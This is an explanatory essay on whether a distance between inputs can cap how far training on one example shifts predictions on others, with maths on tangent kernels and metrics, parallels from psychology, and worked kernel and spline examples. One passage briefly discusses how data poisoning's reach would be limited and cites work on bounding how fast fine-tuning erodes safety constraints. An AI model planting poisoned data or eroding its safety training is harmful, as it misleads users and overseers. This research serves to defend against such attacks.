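# Does Similarity Between Inputs Limit How Far Training on One Example Changes Predictions on Another?

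## What the conjecture says

Training a machine-learning model adjusts a large set of numbers, its parameters, which the model uses for every prediction. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how the model's error on an example would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Because the parameters are shared, a step that corrects the model on one example also shifts its predictions on other inputs. The size of the shift on another input is the example's influence on that input. The conjecture is that there is some way of measuring the distance between two inputs that puts a cap on the influence between them, and that this cap shrinks as the distance grows.

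In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) took a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and trained it for one deliberately large step on a picture of a 4. The probability of the answer "4" rose for that picture and also for a picture of a 9, which looks rather like a 4. The predictions for a picture of a 0 hardly changed.

The same question arises when a developer fine-tunes a chatbot, that is, trains an already trained model further on a small, chosen set of examples. If the developer adds one more question and its answer to that set, which of the model's other answers can change, and by how much? Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, suggest that this influence of one example on other answers may explain some of the false statements that language models produce after fine-tuning. For example, a model may answer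 question A with phrases or facts from the answer to question B.

### Three ways to measure influence

One-step influence is the change in the prediction on a second input after a single gradient step on the first example. It takes little compute and has a simple formula.

Developers rarely stop after one step, so a measure closer to practice is to fine-tune on the example and compare the model before and after. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) did this with Phi-3, a language model with 3.82 billion parameters, in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned a fresh copy on each text in a set and recorded how the loss on every other text changed. The loss, which training tries to reduce, was high when the model gave the words of a text a low probability. They made a single pass over each example, which is hardly more than one step. With more passes,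 the results differ more from the one-step measure, because each step starts from parameters that earlier steps have changed.

Retraining influence is older and takes much more computation. It compares a model trained on all the data with one trained with a single example left out. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) defines it as the loss at the test input without the example minus the loss with it, so a positive number means the example helped. The conjecture concerns only the size of this difference, not its sign.

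These measures can disagree widely. Suppose a training set contains fifty nearly identical photographs of one plane. A gradient step on one of them may substantially change the predictions on the other forty-nine, but leaving it out and retraining changes almost nothing, because the remaining photographs carry the same information. If the model has memorised an unusual example, another step on it has almost no effect because its error is already close to zero, but retraining without it may completely change the model's prediction for that example.

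Two training runs on the same data can produce models that make different predictions on a given input, and this variation can obscure the effect of removing one example. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the number of runs needed to estimate a single example's retraining influence grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. The starting point also matters, because fine-tuning begins with a trained model and retraining begins from scratch. A bound on one of these quantities therefore doesn't necessarily bound the others.

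### The one-step formula

Let f(x, w) be the model's output at input x with parameters w, and suppose for now that the output is a single number. Let L be the loss, y the correct answer for x, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A gradient step on the example (x, y) gives new parameters

w⁺ = w − η · (∂L/∂f) · ∇f(x, w)

Here ∇f(x, w) is the gradient of the output at x, which lists the rate at which the output changes with each parameter. The factor ∂L/∂f is the derivative of the loss at x with respect to the output. For the squared loss ½(f − y)², this derivative is the error, f − y.

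Now take a second input x'. For a small step, the output there changes by roughly the gradient at x' multiplied by the movement of the parameters:

f(x', w⁺) − f(x', w) ≈ ∇f(x', w) · (w⁺ − w)

Putting the first line into the second gives the one-step formula, which He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, derive in this way:

f(x', w⁺) − f(x', w) ≈ −η · K(x', x) · ∂L/∂f, where K(x', x) = ∇f(x', w) · ∇f(x, w)

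K is the tangent kernel, the inner product of the two gradients. It is large when the parameters that matter for x also matter for x' and push both outputs the same way. If the output at x is too high by 2, the learning rate is 0.01 and K(x', x) is 5, the step lowers the output at x' by about 0.01 × 5 × 2 = 0.1. If K were zero, the output at x' would not change, and if K were negative, it would rise.

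The formula leaves out terms of order η². Ren argues that these are negligible over one or a few steps if the learning rate is small, but accepts that they can matter over a long run.

A classifier has one output per class, so K becomes a matrix and the formula gains a factor. In Ren's version, the change in the log-probabilities at x' is approximately −η · A(x') · K(x', x) · G(x). The vector G(x) is the difference between the model's predicted probabilities at x and the correct answer. The matrix A(x') rescales the effect according to the model's current predictions at x'. Only K depends on both inputs, so if one-step influence fades with the distance between them, it must be because of K.

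The size of any cap still depends on the gap, G. In classification, G is the difference between two lists of probabilities, so its length cannot exceed √2. In regression with squared loss, G has no such limit, and the step grows the further the label is from the prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd recall the classical result that one outlier can shift a least-squares fit arbitrarily far. A cap that depends on distance alone therefore needs some limit on how wrong the model can be at x, as well as a fixed learning rate.

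### The statement

A metric is a rule d that assigns a distance to every pair of inputs. The distance is zero only from a point to itself, it is the same in both directions, and it is never longer than a detour through a third point, so d(x, x'') ≤ d(x, x') + d(x', x''). A bounding function φ turns a distance into a number that is never smaller than the influence between two inputs at that distance. With these terms the conjecture is:

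|influence of x on x'| ≤ φ(d(x, x')) for every pair of inputs x and x', where φ decreases as the distance grows.

The cap is the same in both directions because d is symmetric, so it must be at least as large as the larger of the two influences. The influences can differ. Ren finds that the influence between similar-looking digits is not strictly symmetric, and attributes this to the factors A and G, which change when the two inputs swap roles.

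Influence also does not have to fall steadily with distance. For models built on a kernel (here, a fixed formula for the similarity of two inputs), *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (2023) describes cases where adding or removing an example changes the prediction at another input more than at the example itself. This happens when the example is at an intermediate distance from the rest of the training data. A decreasing φ can still be a valid bound in such a case, but it must be loose at short distances.

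The conjecture has no standard published statement, but several definitions come close to it. He and Su call a classifier locally elastic when a training step on x changes the prediction at x' a lot if the two are similar and little if they are not. They define "similar" loosely. For example, an Egyptian cat and a Persian cat are similar, while a German shepherd and a trailer truck are not. Matelsky and colleagues include a decline of influence with distance in meaning among the properties they would want a good learner to have. This describes a desired general tendency and sets no limit on influence.

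The definition in *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability* (Deng, He and Su, 2020) does include a cap. For every possible training set of a given size, removing a training example z must change the loss at any other example z' by at most β(z, z'). But β can be any positive function of the two examples, including their labels. It need not come from a metric, and Deng, He and Su note that it need not be symmetric.

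The conjecture is meant to refine uniform stability, an older condition in which one constant caps the influence between all pairs. The worst pair sets that constant. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Deng and colleagues estimated the largest influence between any two images at 3.05 for a neural network, while the largest average influence of any single training image was 0.02. Nearly all pairs fall far below the constant, and the hope is that distance can identify the few that don't.

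### What the distance may depend on

So far d could be anything, and the content of the conjecture depends heavily on what goes into it.

An input distance is computed from the inputs alone, before any training, such as the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images or the share of words that two sentences have in common. The version of the conjecture that uses input distance is the boldest and the easiest to doubt. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) observe in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* that pixel distance can change a great deal when an image shifts or rotates so slightly that a person would barely notice. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) shows that even for logistic regression, a very simple classifier, the nearest neighbours of a test point are a poor guide to which training points affected its prediction. Training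 points with a high loss have more influence than their position suggests, and the rest of the training data resists changes to the model's parameters in some directions more than in others.

An embedding distance measures how far apart a trained model's internal representations of the two inputs are. For images, a common method is to run both through a network already trained to classify photographs and measure the distance between their activations in one layer. This distance reflects what the pictures show as well as their colours. Charpiat and colleagues object that the choice of layer is arbitrary, and that the network supplying the representations is often not the one being studied.

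Their own proposal leads to a gradient distance. They define the similarity of two inputs as the influence of a training step on one over the other, and a symmetric form of it is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

cos θ = K(x, x') / √(K(x, x) · K(x', x'))

The angle θ can then serve as the distance, with one adjustment. Gradients that point in exactly opposite directions are as far apart as an angle allows, yet a step on one input moves the other strongly, just the wrong way. Since the conjecture concerns the size of the change, opposite gradients have to count as close, which means measuring the angle between the lines on which the gradients lie. (Two different inputs can also share a gradient or a representation and so sit at distance zero, in which case d is what mathematicians call a pseudometric.)

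A gradient distance applies only to one point in training, because the gradients change as the parameters do. Ren tracked K through 1,000 passes over the MNIST data and found that its size changed considerably, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed fairly stable after roughly the first 30 passes.

The versions also differ in when a developer can use them. An input distance can be computed before any training, while an embedding distance requires a trained model. A gradient distance requires the gradients at the moment of the update, when running the step and checking the result would take about as much work.

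### What a true bound would give

If the conjecture held for a distance that can be computed in advance, a developer who corrects one answer could name a radius beyond which no other answer changes by more than a chosen amount. By the triangle inequality, one measured distance would also give a bound for many nearby questions. For example, if the corrected question is at distance 10 from a test question, then every question within distance 2 of the test question is at least 8 away from the corrected one. φ(8) therefore bounds the change in the answers to all of these questions, including those nobody has thought to ask.

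A mislabelled example would have the same limited reach. So would a poisoned one, which an attacker plants in the training data to change a particular prediction. The attacker would have to place it near the target, where a defender could look for it. Many poisoned examples are harder to handle. If the change from each training step is capped, the total change is at most the sum of the caps. Retraining influence can't be bounded by adding up separate effects in this way, since Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a group of related examples often has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects.

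Some open problems in AI safety call for similar bounds. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists an upper bound on how fast a model forgets its safety constraints during continued fine-tuning, and bounds that relate an adversary's influence to the severity of the resulting failure. A cap based on distance would help establish the first if the prompts that test a model's safety lie far from the fine-tuning data.

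Researchers disagree about whether such a cap exists. One view is that influence is local in input space, so training on one example changes predictions on inputs that look similar or have similar meanings, and barely changes the rest. Another is that influence is local only in gradient space, where two inputs can be close without any resemblance a person would notice. Sceptics of both views think influence is not usefully local at all, because training on a narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour on inputs far from any of them. They argue that a cap high enough to allow for such changes would rule out very little.

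## When the bound is trivial and when it says something

The conjecture requires only some distance and some cap that decreases as the distance grows. If neither is specified, it is true of every learning method whose influences have an upper limit, including one that ignores similarity.

The quickest proof sets the distance between any two distinct inputs to 1. This is a metric because it is symmetric and any detour through a third input has length at least 2. Let M be the largest influence in the set of inputs, including the influence of an example on itself. If φ(1) = M and φ(0) is larger, no influence exceeds its cap, and the cap decreases with distance. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, used the same all-or-nothing distance to show that the metric axioms alone are "very weak". Segarra, Roddenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Representations of Networks*, give it as an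 example of a valid metric that discards all the structure of the original data. The resulting bound on influence is uniform stability again, with one constant for all pairs.

### The tightest distance for a given cap

A less wasteful construction starts from φ and works back to the distance. Take any φ that is continuous and strictly decreasing, starts at or above M, and tends to zero as the distance grows. For each pair of inputs, let m(x, x') be the larger of the two influences, and find the distance at which φ has that value:

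ℓ(x, x') = φ⁻¹(m(x, x'))

A strong influence gives a short length and a weak one a long length. If neither input affects the other at all, the length is infinite. If these lengths obeyed the triangle inequality, they could serve as the distance, and the cap would equal the larger influence for every pair. But nothing guarantees this, since the direct length between two inputs may exceed the length of a detour through a third. So define d(x, x') as the length of the shortest path from x to x', where a path may pass through any number of other inputs and its length is the sum of its steps. (With infinitely many inputs, there may be no shortest path, and d is then the greatest lower bound of the path lengths.)

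This d is a distance. It is zero from a point to itself, and it is symmetric because a path is equally long in reverse. It satisfies the triangle inequality because joining the shortest path from x to x' to the shortest path from x' to x'' gives a path from x to x'', and the shortest path between those two cannot be longer. Two different inputs can be at distance zero, for instance if the influence between them equals φ(0), in which case d is only a pseudometric. If no chain of influences connects two inputs, they are infinitely far apart and their cap is zero.

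The bound holds because the direct step from x to x' is a path, so d(x, x') ≤ ℓ(x, x'). Since φ is decreasing, φ(d(x, x')) ≥ φ(ℓ(x, x')) = m(x, x').

No other metric gives a tighter bound with the same φ. Suppose the bound also holds for a metric d'. Then φ(d'(x, x')) ≥ m(x, x'), and therefore d'(x, x') ≤ ℓ(x, x'), for every pair. For any path from x to x' through x₁, …, xₖ, the triangle inequality gives

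d'(x, x') ≤ d'(x, x₁) + … + d'(xₖ, x') ≤ ℓ(x, x₁) + … + ℓ(xₖ, x')

The right-hand side is the length of the path. The inequality holds for every path, so d' ≤ d, and the caps from d' are at least as high as those from d. Brickell, Dhillon and colleagues (2008) prove the same fact in *The Metric Nearness Problem*, as a lemma about repairing faulty distance data. They show that the shortest-path metric is the largest metric that never exceeds the given lengths. Segarra and colleagues show that taking shortest paths is the only method of turning data into a metric that meets two requirements. The method should leave the data unchanged if they already form a metric, and shortening some of the original lengths should never lengthen a resulting distance.

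Even this best possible distance can give a poor bound. Take three inputs A, B and C, and let φ(d) = exp(−d), so ℓ = −ln m.

| Pair | Larger influence | Direct length | Shortest path | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| B–C | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| A–C | 0.01 | 4.605 | 1.386 | 0.25 |

The direct length from A to C is 4.605, but the route through B is only 1.386 long. The triangle inequality limits d(A, C) to at most 1.386, so the cap on A–C is exp(−1.386) = 0.25, which is 25 times the true influence. With an exponential φ, adding distances multiplies caps, so the cap on A–C cannot be lower than 0.5 × 0.5.

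Now suppose B affects every other input, as a fine-tuning example might if it teaches a chatbot to answer every question in French. If B has an influence of 0.5 on each of them, any two inputs are at most 1.386 apart by way of B, so the cap for any pair is at least 0.25, even if the two are unrelated. This holds even if the other inputs don't affect B, because the length between B and another input depends on the larger of their influences on each other.

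Such an example is easy to miss. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, and all influences that don't involve B are 0.01. Only one in 1,000 of the triangle inequalities between the direct lengths fails, yet the cap is 25 times too high for 99.8% of pairs. Gilbert and Jain (2017), in *If it ain't broke, don't fix it*, cite an observation that more than 99% of triangle inequalities hold in many applications. That would also be true of these influences, even though the bound would be useless for nearly all pairs.

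### An exact bound with no content

The factor of 25 depends on the choice of φ. If we replace exp(−d) with 25 · exp(−d), every direct length grows by ln 25, or 3.219, to 3.912 for A–B and B–C and 7.824 for A–C. The detour through B is then as long as the direct route, so the triangle inequality holds and all three caps equal the true influences.

Gilbert and Jain mention the general form of this trick, which turns any table of dissimilarities into a metric by adding a large enough constant. The trick works for any finite set of inputs with no zero influences. A developer can therefore have a bound that is exact for every pair and still learn nothing new from it.

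The drawback appears when the developer tries to use the triangle inequality on an untested input, D. If no influence exceeds 0.5, no two inputs are closer than 3.912. Even if D is at that minimum distance from A, the triangle inequality guarantees only that D is at least 7.824 − 3.912 = 3.912 from C. This caps the influence between C and D at 0.5, which is already the maximum for any pair and is the same cap that the all-or-nothing distance gives.

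### Near inputs cannot refute it

The conjecture sets only an upper limit on how strongly inputs affect each other. Unlike local elasticity, it does not require similar inputs to have a strong effect, so two nearly identical photographs with no effect on each other are consistent with it. Such pairs are common late in training, when the model already fits most examples almost perfectly.

Only a pair of inputs whose influence exceeds φ at the distance between them can refute the bound. If the distance measure places all inputs close together, the bound is therefore hard to refute, but it also rules out very little. Finding that similar inputs affect each other strongly does not support the bound, which depends on how small the influence is between distant inputs.

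### What gives the claim content

The bound is informative only if the distance is fixed before anyone measures the influences it is supposed to bound. The shortest-path distance doesn't meet this condition, because computing it for 1,000 inputs requires all 999,000 influences of one input on another, and a developer who has those can look up the answer. Word overlap meets the condition, and so does an embedding distance from a separate model trained earlier. A distance built from one model's influences can also give a real prediction if researchers fix it and then apply it to a second model.

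Fixing the distance does not make the bound informative, because we can always find a φ that satisfies it. Let φ(t) be the largest influence between any two inputs at distance t or more. This function never increases with t, and it bounds the influence between every pair. It works even if the distances are random numbers between 1 and 2, which form a metric because any detour through a third input has length at least 2. With random distances, though, the places where φ drops in one model would not help us predict influence in another. The same φ should therefore hold for many models, including models not used to choose it, at a stated learning rate and with a stated limit on the model's error.

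Finally, the bound has to be tight enough to use. Suppose the developer of the three-input model will accept no change above 0.05. The true influence between A and C is 0.01, which is acceptable, but a bound of 0.25 is too loose to show that. φ has to fall below the developer's tolerance within the range of distances that real inputs cover.

### The same dispute in psychology

Psychologists have argued for decades about a similar claim. An animal that has learned to respond to one colour will also respond, less reliably, to similar colours. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed that any set of stimuli has a "psychological space" in which the probability of generalizing from one stimulus to another falls approximately exponentially with the distance between them. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*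 (2017) writes the law as exp(−d), the function in the three-input example.

Researchers build the space from similarity judgments, or from records of which stimuli people confuse, using multidimensional scaling to place similar stimuli close together. This is less circular than the shortest-path construction because the space has few dimensions. A set of 120 images has 7,140 pairs, and a general metric allows their distances to be chosen almost freely. In a four-dimensional space, 480 coordinates determine all of those distances, so a poor fit is quite possible. The exponential shape is a further claim, because the scaling method Shepard used assumes only that similarity falls with distance.

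Shepard also gave a reason to expect an exponential, and Shepard and Kannappan summarise his argument in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. Suppose an animal discovers that a plant is edible. The plant belongs to some natural kind, which occupies a region of the psychological space, but the animal doesn't know where the region lies or how large it is. The chance that a second plant is edible is the chance that a region containing the first plant also contains the second.

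The calculation is short if the space is a line. A region of length s can cover the first plant in a range of positions of length s. In s − d of these it also covers a second plant at distance d, provided that s is greater than d. If p(s) is the prior probability density of each size, the chance that the second plant is edible is

g(d) = ∫_d^∞ p(s) (s − d) ds / ∫_0^∞ p(s) s ds

With p(s) = μ · exp(−μs), which assumes the least about the size given its average, the top integral is exp(−μd)/μ and the bottom one is 1/μ, so g(d) is exactly exp(−μd). Shepard and Kannappan report that any reasonable prior gives something close to an exponential. The argument describes what a sensible learner would conclude from one example, and gradient descent need not behave that way.

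Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, thinks Shepard's explanation in terms of regions is unnecessary. He argues that the exponential follows from the assumption that shifting a perceptual scale by a constant makes no difference. Adding a constant to every distance only multiplies an exponential curve by a constant, as the factor of 25 did above. If Frank is right, a good exponential fit is weak evidence for Shepard's explanation.

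The exponential curve fits people's judgments well. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) analysed 605,019 judgments of photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, with 120 images in each category. Some participants rated how similar two images were. Others answered questions such as how likely one animal was to have a certain enzyme if the other had it. After correction for noise in the ratings, the curve's predictions had an average correlation of .96 with the data. But the distances came from the same judgments, and Marjieh and colleagues combined the two directions of each enzyme question into one symmetric score before fitting the curve. They therefore tested the shape of an average curve, but not whether a distance fixed in advance limits generalisation or whether generalisation is symmetric.

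Other data fit an exponential less well. In Nosofsky's (1988) experiments on identifying and categorising stimuli, similarity followed a Gaussian curve, which is flatter than an exponential at short distances. Chater, Vitanyi and Stewart, in *Universal generalization and universal inter-item confusability*, object that Shepard's data measure how often people confuse two items, while his theory is about how they generalise from one item to another. For example, a person can tell two plants apart and still expect both to be edible.

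Tversky directly challenged the idea that similarity is a metric by showing that it can be asymmetric. In one experiment, 66 of 69 people preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than that China is similar to North Korea. In *Studies of Similarity*, Tversky and Gati asked two groups to rate the same 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders. People rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the reverse, by an average of 0.42 points on a 20-point scale. Morse code, one of the examples Shepard had used for his law, gave a similar result. In 336 of 555 comparisons between signals of different lengths, listeners judged the two to be the same more often when the shorter came first, compared with 181 where they did so more often when the longer came first.

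These asymmetries are evidence against a law that makes similarity a function of distance. They are less of a problem for an upper bound, which only has to hold for the larger of the two directions. In the Morse code data, the two directions differed by 3.3 percentage points on average, so a symmetric bound would be only slightly looser than one set separately for each direction. The difference could be far greater in neural networks, where measured influence can also depend on direction and language models trained on "A is B" may fail on "B is A".

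Tversky's objection to the triangle inequality has the same structure as the three-input example. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar. Tversky accepts that ratings alone cannot easily refute the inequality, because a rating scale has no natural zero and adding a large enough constant to every dissimilarity always restores it. The objection counts against the inequality only when something fixes how similarity relates to distance, as a fixed φ does for influence.

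A result from Tversky and Gati is harder to explain with a single distance. They asked one group which pair of countries was more similar, West and East Germany or Ceylon and Nepal, and asked another group which pair was more different. In the first group 66.7% chose the Germanys, and in the second 70% did. If both groups had relied on the same distance, the two figures should add up to about 100. Tversky and Gati suggest that people give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity and to distinguishing features when they judge difference. The Germanys, which the participants knew well, had many of both.

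Chater and Vitányi (2001) later tried to keep Shepard's law without his Euclidean space, because they doubted that complex stimuli fit into one. In *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, they replace Euclidean distance with a distance based on the length of the shortest computer program that turns one item into the other. This distance is fixed before any experiment, but no algorithm can compute it in general.

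*Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* describes how Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) extended Shepard's reasoning about unknown regions to several examples at once. The learner considers many sets of things that might share a property and adds up the probabilities of the sets that contain the new item. The sets need not be regions of a space, and the result need not be symmetric. Suppose the only candidates are birds, swimmers and Antarctic animals, all equally likely. A robin belongs only to the first set and a penguin to all three. If robins have the property, penguins must have it too, but if penguins have it, the chance that robins do is one in three. If the learner then finds that seals also have it, the chance for robins drops to zero. Learning about seals doesn't change the distance between a penguin and a robin, so no function of that distance alone can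 give both probabilities.

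## Learning methods for which the bound can be proved or refuted

Some learning methods are simple enough that influence has an exact formula. For these methods, we can choose the ordinary distance between inputs in advance and check whether there is a cap on influence that decreases as that distance grows.

### Nearest neighbour

A nearest-neighbour model stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. Each example determines the predictions in its cell, which is the set of inputs closer to that example than to any other. Removing an example can change predictions only inside its cell.

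Suppose the inputs are numbers and the training examples lie at 0, 1, 2 and 10. The cell of the example at 1 runs from 0.5 to 1.5, so removing that example can change predictions only within 0.5 of it. The example at 10 has no neighbour on its right, so its cell runs from 6 to infinity, and removing the example can change the prediction at 1,000.

A bound therefore needs an assumption about how dense the data are. Let h be the largest distance from any possible input to its nearest training example. An example can't be the nearest one to an input more than h away, so it has no influence there. If the labels lie between 0 and 1, φ can be 1 up to distance h and 0 after that. For inputs between 0 and 10, the four examples above give h = 4, while an example at every whole number gives h = 0.5.

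This is about as strong as the conjecture can get. The bound can be calculated without seeing any labels, and it is exactly zero for inputs more than h apart. Its weakness is that h is rarely small when inputs have many features.

### A single step with a Gaussian kernel

A kernel model predicts by adding up bumps, one centred on each training example, and training sets their heights. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, each bump has the shape exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from its centre. By the one-step formula, a gradient step on one example changes the prediction at distance d by the learning rate times the error times the kernel's value at d. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of 1, the prediction changes by 0.1 at the example itself, 0.061 at distance 1, 0.014 at distance 2 and 0.0011 at distance 3.

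The formula is exact for this model because the kernel does not change during training. If the error never exceeds E, then φ(d) = η · E · exp(−d²/2) caps the change in prediction at every step, and no smaller cap is valid. This cap holds for any training set, dense or sparse. Swapping the two inputs does not change the kernel's value.

The result still holds when the step is repeated on the same example. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the total change approaches 1 at the example and 0.135 at distance 2. But a developer usually wants the model to keep fitting its other examples. Further training then has to undo the change at each of those, and each correction also changes the predictions at nearby inputs.

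### Kernel models that fit every example

If training continues until the model fits every label exactly, its prediction at x' is a sum over the training examples, Σ yᵢ · χᵢ(x'). The function χᵢ, called the Lagrange function of example i, equals 1 at that example's input and 0 at every other training input. Raising the label yᵢ by 1 therefore changes the prediction at x' by χᵢ(x').

The same function describes retraining influence. Let f be the model trained on everything and f₋ᵢ the model trained without example i. The two agree at all the other training inputs, so their difference must be a multiple of χᵢ:

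f(x') − f₋ᵢ(x') = (yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)) · χᵢ(x')

The first factor is the error at xᵢ of a model trained without that example. Only the Lagrange function χᵢ depends on x', so the effect of removing the example shrinks with distance exactly as fast as χᵢ does.

Hangelbroek, Narcowich and Ward (2009), in *Kernel Approximation on Manifolds I*, prove that for certain kernels this decay is exponential. Let q be half the smallest gap between two training inputs and D the number of dimensions. Then

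|χᵢ(x')| ≤ C · (h/q)^(m − D/2) · exp(−ν · d(xᵢ, x')/h)

where C and ν are positive constants that do not depend on the number of examples. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The kernel must come from a family for which the fitted function has the least "energy" of all functions through the data. Energy here is a total of squared values and squared derivatives up to order m, with m greater than D/2.
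- The training inputs must cover the whole space closely enough, and without tight clusters, because a large h/q loosens the cap.
- The space must be ordinary Euclidean space or a closed curved one such as a sphere. On a curved space the cap stops falling at a fixed distance and stays level after that.

The proof relies on χᵢ having the least energy of any function with the required values at the training inputs. Multiplying χᵢ by a smooth factor that is 1 up to some radius and drops to 0 across a thin ring leaves those values unchanged, so the product has at least as much energy as χᵢ. The energy of χᵢ beyond the radius is therefore at most a constant times its energy near the ring. So each ring, with a width proportional to h, contains at least a fixed share of the remaining energy, and what remains shrinks by a constant factor from one ring to the next. Since χᵢ is zero at so many training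 inputs, low energy also forces its values to be small.

The effect of a training example can be local even if the kernel is not. A cubic spline is the curve that passes through a set of points with the smallest total squared second derivative. Its kernel is |x − x'|³, which grows with distance. If there is a training point at every whole number, raising the value at 0 by 1 changes the curve by 0.60 at 0.5, −0.13 at 1.5, 0.034 at 2.5 and −0.009 at 3.5. Each further training point multiplies the change by about −0.27. A single gradient step on this model has effects that grow with distance, but a full fit cancels them.

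Hangelbroek, Narcowich and Ward (2010), in *Polyharmonic and Related Kernels on Manifolds*, treat a wider class of kernels, including some with simple formulas on spheres. They prove that the Lagrange functions for these kernels decay at least as fast as an inverse power of the distance, and exponentially only in certain cases.

Fitting noisy labels exactly is a poor idea, so a smoothing spline minimises the squared errors plus λ times the total squared second derivative. Nychka (1995) points out in *Splines as Local Smoothers* that the prediction is a local weighted average of the labels. The weight on a label is how much the prediction changes when that label is raised by 1, and its size falls exponentially with the distance between that label's input and the point where the prediction is made.

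Silverman (1984), in *Spline Smoothing*, showed that the weights approximately follow a kernel whose bandwidth, or reach, depends on how dense the data are nearby. For evenly spread data, and away from the ends, they are proportional to

exp(−|u|/√2) · sin(|u|/√2 + π/4)

where u is the distance divided by the bandwidth. The bandwidth varies as the fourth root of λ divided by the density, so a region with sixteen times as many examples has half the reach.

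In all of these fitted models, how far an example's influence extends depends on the spacing of the other examples. A distance of 3 may be far in a crowded region and near in an empty one. A tight bound for a fitted model therefore has to divide the distance by the spacing of the data.

### The most affected input can be somewhere else

Suppose a model with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 exactly fits three training examples, at inputs 0, 1 and 2. Raising the label at 0 by 1 raises the prediction there by 1 but raises the prediction at −0.4 by 1.16. The predictions at 1 and 2 must still match their labels, so the largest change occurs to the left of 0, where there are no examples.

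*Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* gives a formula for the slope of the influence at the removed example, which shows whether the influence can peak there. The formula is a product that includes the squared error at that example of a model trained without it and a measure of how strongly the kernel ties the example to the rest of the data. If either factor is close to zero, so is the slope. Otherwise, the influence rises in some direction away from the example, so its peak must lie elsewhere. The paper also proves that, for an isolated example, any nearby point where the slope is zero is a local peak.

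One test used ten inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, labelled with their sines, and searched for the extra example with the steepest slope. That example was at 3.9, just outside the bulk of the data. Another test used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a Gaussian kernel. In most runs, the input whose prediction changed most looked similar, but not identical, to the removed image.

This can require only a slightly looser cap. In the three-point example, the cap has to be 1.16 instead of 1 at distances up to 0.4.

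### Linear models and parabolas

The simplest linear model has one parameter and no intercept: f(x) = w · x. Its gradient with respect to w is x, so the tangent kernel is x · x'. A training step at x = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of 1 raises w by 0.1. This raises the prediction at x = 1 by 0.1 and the prediction at x = 10 by 1. In *Neurashed*, Su (2021) attributes the lack of local elasticity in linear classifiers to this "leverage effect", in which a small change in slope moves distant predictions the most.

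Whether a decreasing φ gives a useful cap depends on the range of possible inputs. If inputs range from −10 to 10, the kernel reaches its largest absolute value, 100, both when the two inputs are 10 and when one is −10 and the other is 10. The second pair is as far apart as inputs can be, so a decreasing φ must be at least 100 at every distance and is no better than a constant. If inputs range only from 0 to 10, the largest possible kernel at distance d is 10 · (10 − d), which decreases with d. The conjecture is then true, even though a training step on the input 1 still changes the prediction at 10 more than the prediction at 1.

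A parabola's predictions can change even more. If a parabola is fitted exactly through training points at 0, 1 and 2, raising the value at 0 by 1 and refitting changes the prediction at x by (x − 1)(x − 2)/2, which is 36 at x = 10 and 4,851 at x = 100. The table compares this with the effect of the same change on other models fitted to the same three points. The spline continues as a straight line beyond the data.

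| Model | Change at −8 | Change at 0 | Change at 1.5 | Change at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian kernel, width 1 | 0.00 | 1 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Cubic spline | 11 | 1 | −0.09 | 2 |
| Parabola | 45 | 1 | −0.13 | 36 |

At 1.5, which lies between training points, the parabola is about as local as the Gaussian kernel. The large differences in locality occur outside the range of the training data. The spline is not local there either, which is why the exponential decay theorem requires training inputs everywhere.

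More data would fix the spline but not the parabola. Suppose we fit a parabola by least squares to many evenly spaced points and raise the label at the left end. The prediction at the right end changes a third as much as the one at the left end, and twice as much as the one in the middle. These ratios stay the same however many points we add. Each label has less effect, but a model with three coefficients cannot change in one place only.

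### Very wide neural networks

None of the kernel results apply directly to an ordinary neural network, because its tangent kernel changes during training. They do apply in the limit where each layer has infinitely many units, because the architecture then determines the tangent kernel, which stays constant during training. Whether one-step influence is local in that limit depends on the kernel's shape, and depth has a large effect on that shape.

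Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2019), in *Order and Chaos*, study fully connected networks whose inputs all have the same length. They look at the cosine of the angle between the gradients at two inputs, which is 1 when the inputs are identical. The outcome depends on a number r. It is the average squared slope of the activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies), multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the network gives more weight to its bias terms. For a smooth activation function and L layers:

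- If r < 1, the cosine is at least 1 − C · L · rᴸ for every pair of inputs. As depth grows, the kernel becomes flat, and a step on any example moves all predictions alike. Jacot and colleagues call this order.
- If r > 1, the size of the cosine is at most C · aᴸ, with a < 1, for any two inputs that are neither identical nor opposite. The kernel becomes a spike, and a step on one example moves almost nothing else. This is chaos.

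The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is just on the flat side whenever biases have any weight. With the bias setting in Jacot and colleagues' experiments, r is 0.99, so the kernel flattens slowly. Layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity, can move the network to the chaotic side.

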